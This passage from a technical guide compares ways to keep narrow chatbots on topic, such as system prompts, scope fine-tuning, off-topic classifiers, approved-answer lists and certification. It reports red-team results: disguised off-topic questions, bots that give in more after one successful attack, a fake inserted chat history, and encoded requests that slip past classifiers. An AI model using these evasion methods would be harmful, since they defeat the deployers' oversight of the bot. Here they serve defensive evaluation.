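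After any of these changes, the first sign of trouble will often be a rise in abstentions on one subject. If the bot normally abstains on 10% of questions and gets 50 questions a day about a new router, it should abstain on about five of them, and 15 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Staff should read those conversations before anyone raises k, because the increase could also come from people who mention the router and then ask for something off-topic, such as a poem.

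## Choosing certification, other safeguards, or both

A domain certificate covers only one kind of failure, so the internet provider would need other safeguards as well, and some of them might make the certificate unnecessary. The table compares the options by what they guarantee, for which inputs, how many good answers they lose and what access to the model they need. The figures for lost answers come from different tests, so we can't use them to rank the methods.

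| Method | What it guarantees | For which inputs | Good questions or answers refused | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing | None | Under 1% to 35%, depending on the model | Ordinary use |
| Fine-tuning for scope | Nothing | None | 0% to 26%, depending on the method | The model's weights, or a vendor's training service |
| Off-topic classifier | Nothing beyond a measured error rate | Inputs like the test data | About 1% in one test | Text only |
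| Approved answers | No other text ever appears | All | Every question the list doesn't cover | Text only |
| Constrained decoding | The answer has a fixed form | All | Answers that don't fit the form | Control of sampling, or a service that offers it |
| VALID or PRISM | A limit on each exact off-topic answer | All | 15% to more than half in tests of VALID | Token probabilities |
| Certificate for altered prompts | A known type of attack usually fails | Prompts with limited changes | Some, because the model reads damaged prompts | Text only |
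| Conformal calibration | A limit on the average error rate | Inputs like the calibration data | Few if a score separates good answers from bad ones | A score for each answer |
| Prompt verifier | A limit on the total probability of breaking a rule | One given prompt | None, because it only measures | Token probabilities |

### System prompts and fine-tuning

A system prompt is the easiest safeguard to add, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 narrow bots, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the bot should answer and refuse, and included rules against prompt injection and a standard refusal. They asked each bot 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects. They also had a language model disguise every exam question as something the bot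 should answer. These are the English results for six of the 26 models.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
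| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A provider that tested Qwen3 only on plain off-topic questions would think it had almost solved the problem. The best closed models resisted disguised questions as well as plain ones, but the benchmark uses one style of disguise, and an attacker can keep trying others. Lei and colleagues got a leading model to answer a coding question by changing the prompt further. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so a deployer should run the same kind of test on the model it plans to use.

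Small changes to the prompt had large effects, some of them harmful. With a reminder after each question to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt, Llama 3.3 refused 85% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98% of the good ones. The same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper closed model, refuse 43% of good questions.

A successful attack also makes the next one easier. In a test with a human-resources bot, Llama 3.3 refused 69% of disguised questions at the start of a conversation but only 3% after it had answered one.

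Fine-tuning can make refusals more reliable, but the result depends on the training examples. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared several training methods, mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to perform language tasks such as summarising and refuse everything else, but its training examples of what to refuse covered only maths and programming. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it to refuse 95% of new maths and programming requests, while wrongly refusing only 1% of good requests. However, it refused only 28% of other off-topic requests, whereas the same model with only a system prompt refused 42%.

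The model had probably learned to recognise maths and programming rather than the limits of its job. Ordinary fine-tuning did much better with more varied examples. Most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples, so the internet provider should collect many kinds of off-topic requests before it collects many of each kind.

Yunis and colleagues also tried Circuit Breakers, a method that alters the model's internal activity on off-topic requests until its output breaks down. It stopped 79% of the unfamiliar off-topic requests but also 10% of legitimate requests. The output was often a single repeated token, so a deployer would need software to replace it with a polite refusal. Circuit Breakers resisted attacks better than ordinary fine-tuning, but Yunis and colleagues concluded that none of their methods was "even close to perfect" under attack.

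### Classifiers on questions and answers

A separate classifier can refuse a question before it reaches the base model, or check the answer before the customer sees it. The detectors that Chua and colleagues built take both the system prompt and the customer's question as input, so one detector can serve bots with different jobs. Each check took about 0.03 seconds on an Nvidia T4, an older data-centre chip.

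The detector that caught 99% of off-topic prompts in generated test data is a cross-encoder, which reads both prompts as one text. The bi-encoder version, which first processes the two prompts separately, caught 95%. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the bi-encoder caught 99% and the cross-encoder only 83%. A provider that compared them only on generated data would have chosen the one that did worse on HarmBench.

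False alarms also make up a smaller share of refusals in such tests than they would in use. In the generated data, where half the prompts were off-topic, about 1% of the cross-encoder's refusals were mistakes, which means it refused roughly 1% of good questions. If the internet provider receives 10,000 questions a day and 5% are off-topic, the detector would correctly refuse 495 and wrongly refuse about 95, so one refusal in six would be a mistake.

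Some specialised assistants already use such checks. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a support bot for scientists who submit protein structures to a database. A language model first checks whether each message is on topic, letting greetings through and rejecting sales pitches and job applications. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) measures how similar the question, and later the answer, is to the documents it has retrieved, and rejects either one if it falls below a cutoff. A similarity cutoff is easy to build but may miss many off-topic messages. Chua and colleagues tested one that compared the customer's prompt with the system prompt, and it caught only 42% of off-topic prompts.

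Using a classifier to check the answer helps against disguised questions, because a Python program is recognizable however the question was worded. An attacker might then ask for the program in an encoded form that wasn't in the classifier's training data. VALID's guide should handle this better, since it gives low scores to all unfamiliar text.

A deployer with access to the model's internal activity can also use it to detect off-topic requests. Yunis and colleagues trained a small classifier on this activity that caught 91% of unfamiliar off-topic requests but refused 19% of good ones. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) trained a similar check using only on-topic text, by recording which internal features usually follow one another from layer to layer. The check worked less well when on-topic and off-topic text had the same style. The internet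 provider would face that problem with questions about laptop repair.

### A bank's layered checks

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British bank NatWest combined several of these safeguards. The bank's bot talks to customers who report a suspicious payment, then classifies each case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive. The bot uses outside vendors' closed models, which the bank controls only through prompts.

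Amazon's filtering service screens for harmful and manipulative content. The bank's own input checks block messages in languages other than English, questions about internal processes, and requests for products the bot may not discuss. Other checks examine the bot's answers. A separate model checks for customers who seem vulnerable or want to stop, and directs them to a more suitable channel, such as a specialist phone line. Testers then attacked the whole system, for example by inserting a fake chat history. The team fixed the weaknesses this exposed and replayed the attacks.

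The input checks detected prompt injection and hate speech with over 98% accuracy, and the output checks detected invented content with over 95% accuracy. Atreya and colleagues don't report how many off-topic requests got through or how many good messages the checks blocked, so another deployer can't use these figures to estimate either error rate for the same design. They call the agent deployed but also discuss what production use may require, and the published results come from simulated customers and expert testers.

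The design is still a good example. The conversation is free text, but the decision that matters most to the customer has only four possible values. An attacker who manipulates that decision can only make the classifier send a case to the wrong team.

### Approved answers and constrained decoding

A deployer can go further and have the model choose from a fixed list of complete answers. The model returns a number, and ordinary software looks up the answer with that number. If the model returns anything else, the software shows a standard message. Any other text then has zero probability after every prompt. Unlike VALID's limits, this guarantee also covers the combined probability of all off-topic answers, which is zero too. The method needs no access to the model's probabilities, and the deployer can verify the guarantee by reading a few lines of code.

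The model can still pick the wrong answer, and customers with an unusual problem get no help. Adding more answers helps some of them but makes it harder to choose correctly and to keep every answer up to date. The software can fill in details such as dates and amounts from the company's records, as long as the model doesn't write them.

Constrained decoding is more flexible. At each step, the sampling software removes every token that would break a set of rules, so the output always has the right form. For example, the rules could require one of six categories, a valid date and a short message, but the model could still put a Python program in the message. The university assistant in *Carolina Guide* (2026) produces structured outputs but still checks each draft against its policies, which is sensible for any bot whose output includes free text.

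### Other formal guarantees

Some certificates cover prompts that an attacker has changed in a limited way. An early example, erase-and-check by Kumar and colleagues, deletes tokens from a prompt and tests what remains with a safety filter, so it can detect a harmful request with a short adversarial string attached. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) shows that the method doesn't protect against requests reworded as role play, because deleting part of the prompt doesn't remove the role-play framing.

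SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each and follows the majority result, so the customer gets an answer to a slightly garbled question. SmoothLLM's original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters of the hostile string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that attack success fell gradually as more characters changed. In one fitted curve, 10% of attacks still worked after ten characters had changed, and about 4% would work no matter how many changed.

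Their newer certificate allows for this, but it needs an estimate, based on known attacks, of how often altered attacks succeed. A new attack that tolerates more changes would make the certificate wrong, which can't happen with VALID. Also, many off-topic requests are plain questions with no hostile string to disrupt.

Conformal methods limit the average rate of bad answers for questions like those in a labelled sample. Each answer gets a score for how suspicious it is, and the bot abstains when the score is above a cutoff. The deployer chooses the highest cutoff that lets through few enough of the sample's bad answers to meet a target rate. In an example from *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), with 300 labelled cases and a target of 6.5%, the cutoff may let through at most 18 wrong answers. The calculation counts the next, unseen case as another wrong answer, so the expected share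 of questions that get a wrong answer is at most 19/301, or 6.3%.

The internet provider could apply this method to off-topic answers. With 10,000 labelled exchanges and a target rate of one in 1,000, at most nine off-topic answers in the sample could pass. This limits off-topic answers as a group, which VALID can't do, and the same method works for wrong answers about fees. But 10,000 examples can't support a guarantee much below one in 10,000, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker's questions, because they don't resemble the sample. The limit is also an average over possible samples, so a provider with an unlucky sample can have a higher rate.

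*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share of questions on which such a bot must abstain: (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the share of its drafts that are bad and α is the target. With 5% of drafts off-topic and a target of 0.1%, the bot must abstain on at least 4.9% of questions. If the score were perfect, the bot would withhold only off-topic drafts. A weaker score makes it refuse good answers as well.

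Verifiers examine one prompt at a time. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes a range for the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt obeys a rule. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer and looks up the probabilities of all its possible next tokens. A fixed check, such as a classifier, labels each finished answer. If answers with a total probability of 70% have passed, 10% have failed, and 20% are unfinished, the probability of obeying the rule is between 70% and 90%.

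BEAVER's guarantee covers every answer that breaks the rule but only one prompt, which is nearly the reverse of VALID's guarantee. The internet provider could use BEAVER to examine jailbreaks it already knows about. If the base model has at most a 1% probability of going off topic after a particular prompt, VALID's proof implies that the certified system's probability is at most T_max times that, or 5% with five tries.

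Long answers are a problem, however, because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. Wadhwa and colleagues tested answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the 32-token tests took about two minutes per prompt. They called a prompt risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. When they checked a small Qwen3 model for insecure code, they classified 103 of 300 prompts as risky and 54 as safe, but could not classify the other 143.

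### A retailer that uses a closed model service

An online retailer's main worries are strangers using its chatbot for free on unrelated tasks and embarrassing screenshots. It should not start with certification, because its vendor may not supply the token probabilities that VALID needs. Certification would also be of little help against a rude poem about the company, because it limits the probability of each exact wording and any wording would be embarrassing.

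The retailer should test models with disguised questions, choose one that resists them, and add an off-topic classifier. It should also limit the length of answers and the number of requests per user, because these limits reduce the cost of misuse even when every other check fails. It should take prices and refund terms from its database.

The retailer can't work out the combined protection from the separate scores. Claude Opus 4.1 answered about 5% of the disguised questions in OffTopicEval, and Chua and colleagues' cross-encoder missed 32% of hostile prompts in another test. Multiplying these gives a combined failure rate of about 1.5%, but that estimate holds only if the two fail independently, and a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) raises the same problem for formal guarantees, since separate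 limits at each stage don't automatically give a limit for the whole system. The retailer should therefore run its attack prompts and a sample of ordinary questions through the complete system, and count how many attacks get through and how many ordinary questions are refused.

If the tests show too many false refusals, the retailer could adopt a feature of the university assistant. When that system rejects a question as out of scope, it looks for related material it can discuss and offers the user a reworded question to click on.

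### A health service that runs open weights

A health service with its own copy of an open model can use every method in the table. It also has a better reason to want a certificate, because one harmful answer can injure someone and the service may have to show an auditor how it controls that risk. But the most likely serious failure is wrong medical advice, which the certificate doesn't cover because such advice is on topic. The service should address that first, by using approved text for doses and emergencies and by sending urgent cases to staff before the bot tries to answer.

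For other answers, the service could calibrate an accuracy check with conformal methods. *CARE* (2026) does this for invented content in medical summaries. The guarantee holds only on average over documents like those in the calibration set, so the service would have to recalibrate when it adds a new clinic or kind of patient.

Certification is then worth trying as an additional layer. The service can combine it with scope fine-tuning and an extra classifier without weakening the certified limits, but the service has to monitor the total number of refusals. In VALID's original medical test, setting ε to 10⁻⁵ led it to refuse 15% of good answers. If the service handled 10,000 good questions a day and the same rate applied, staff would have to handle 1,500 of them. At five minutes each, that is 125 hours of work a day.

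The service should therefore first decide how many refusals its staff can handle. It can then train both kinds of guide model and measure ε at that refusal rate on answers from its own base model. If ε meets the target, the service should keep the certificate and state clearly that the certificate applies to exact wordings. If ε is close to 1 or far above the target, spending the money on checking medical accuracy would do more good.

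### A firm with fifty standard answers

A small firm whose staff already answer most questions from a list of fifty replies should use that list. The model only has to pick a reply or choose "none of these", which sends the customer to a person. VALID would be worse here because it would require a guide model and replace a zero probability of an off-topic reply with a small positive limit.

Before launch, the firm should take a few hundred past questions and have staff mark the right reply to each. If the fifty replies cover 80% of the questions, one customer in five will need a person, and the firm can decide whether to accept that or write more replies. The same sample shows how often the model picks the wrong reply. The firm can then set a conformal cutoff on the model's confidence, so that doubtful cases also go to staff. It should also rewrite any reply that would be dangerous if sent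 in response to the wrong question.

If the firm later wanted the model to rephrase the replies in a friendlier tone, the guarantee would no longer hold, because the model would be writing free text again. The firm would then need the same checks as the retailer.
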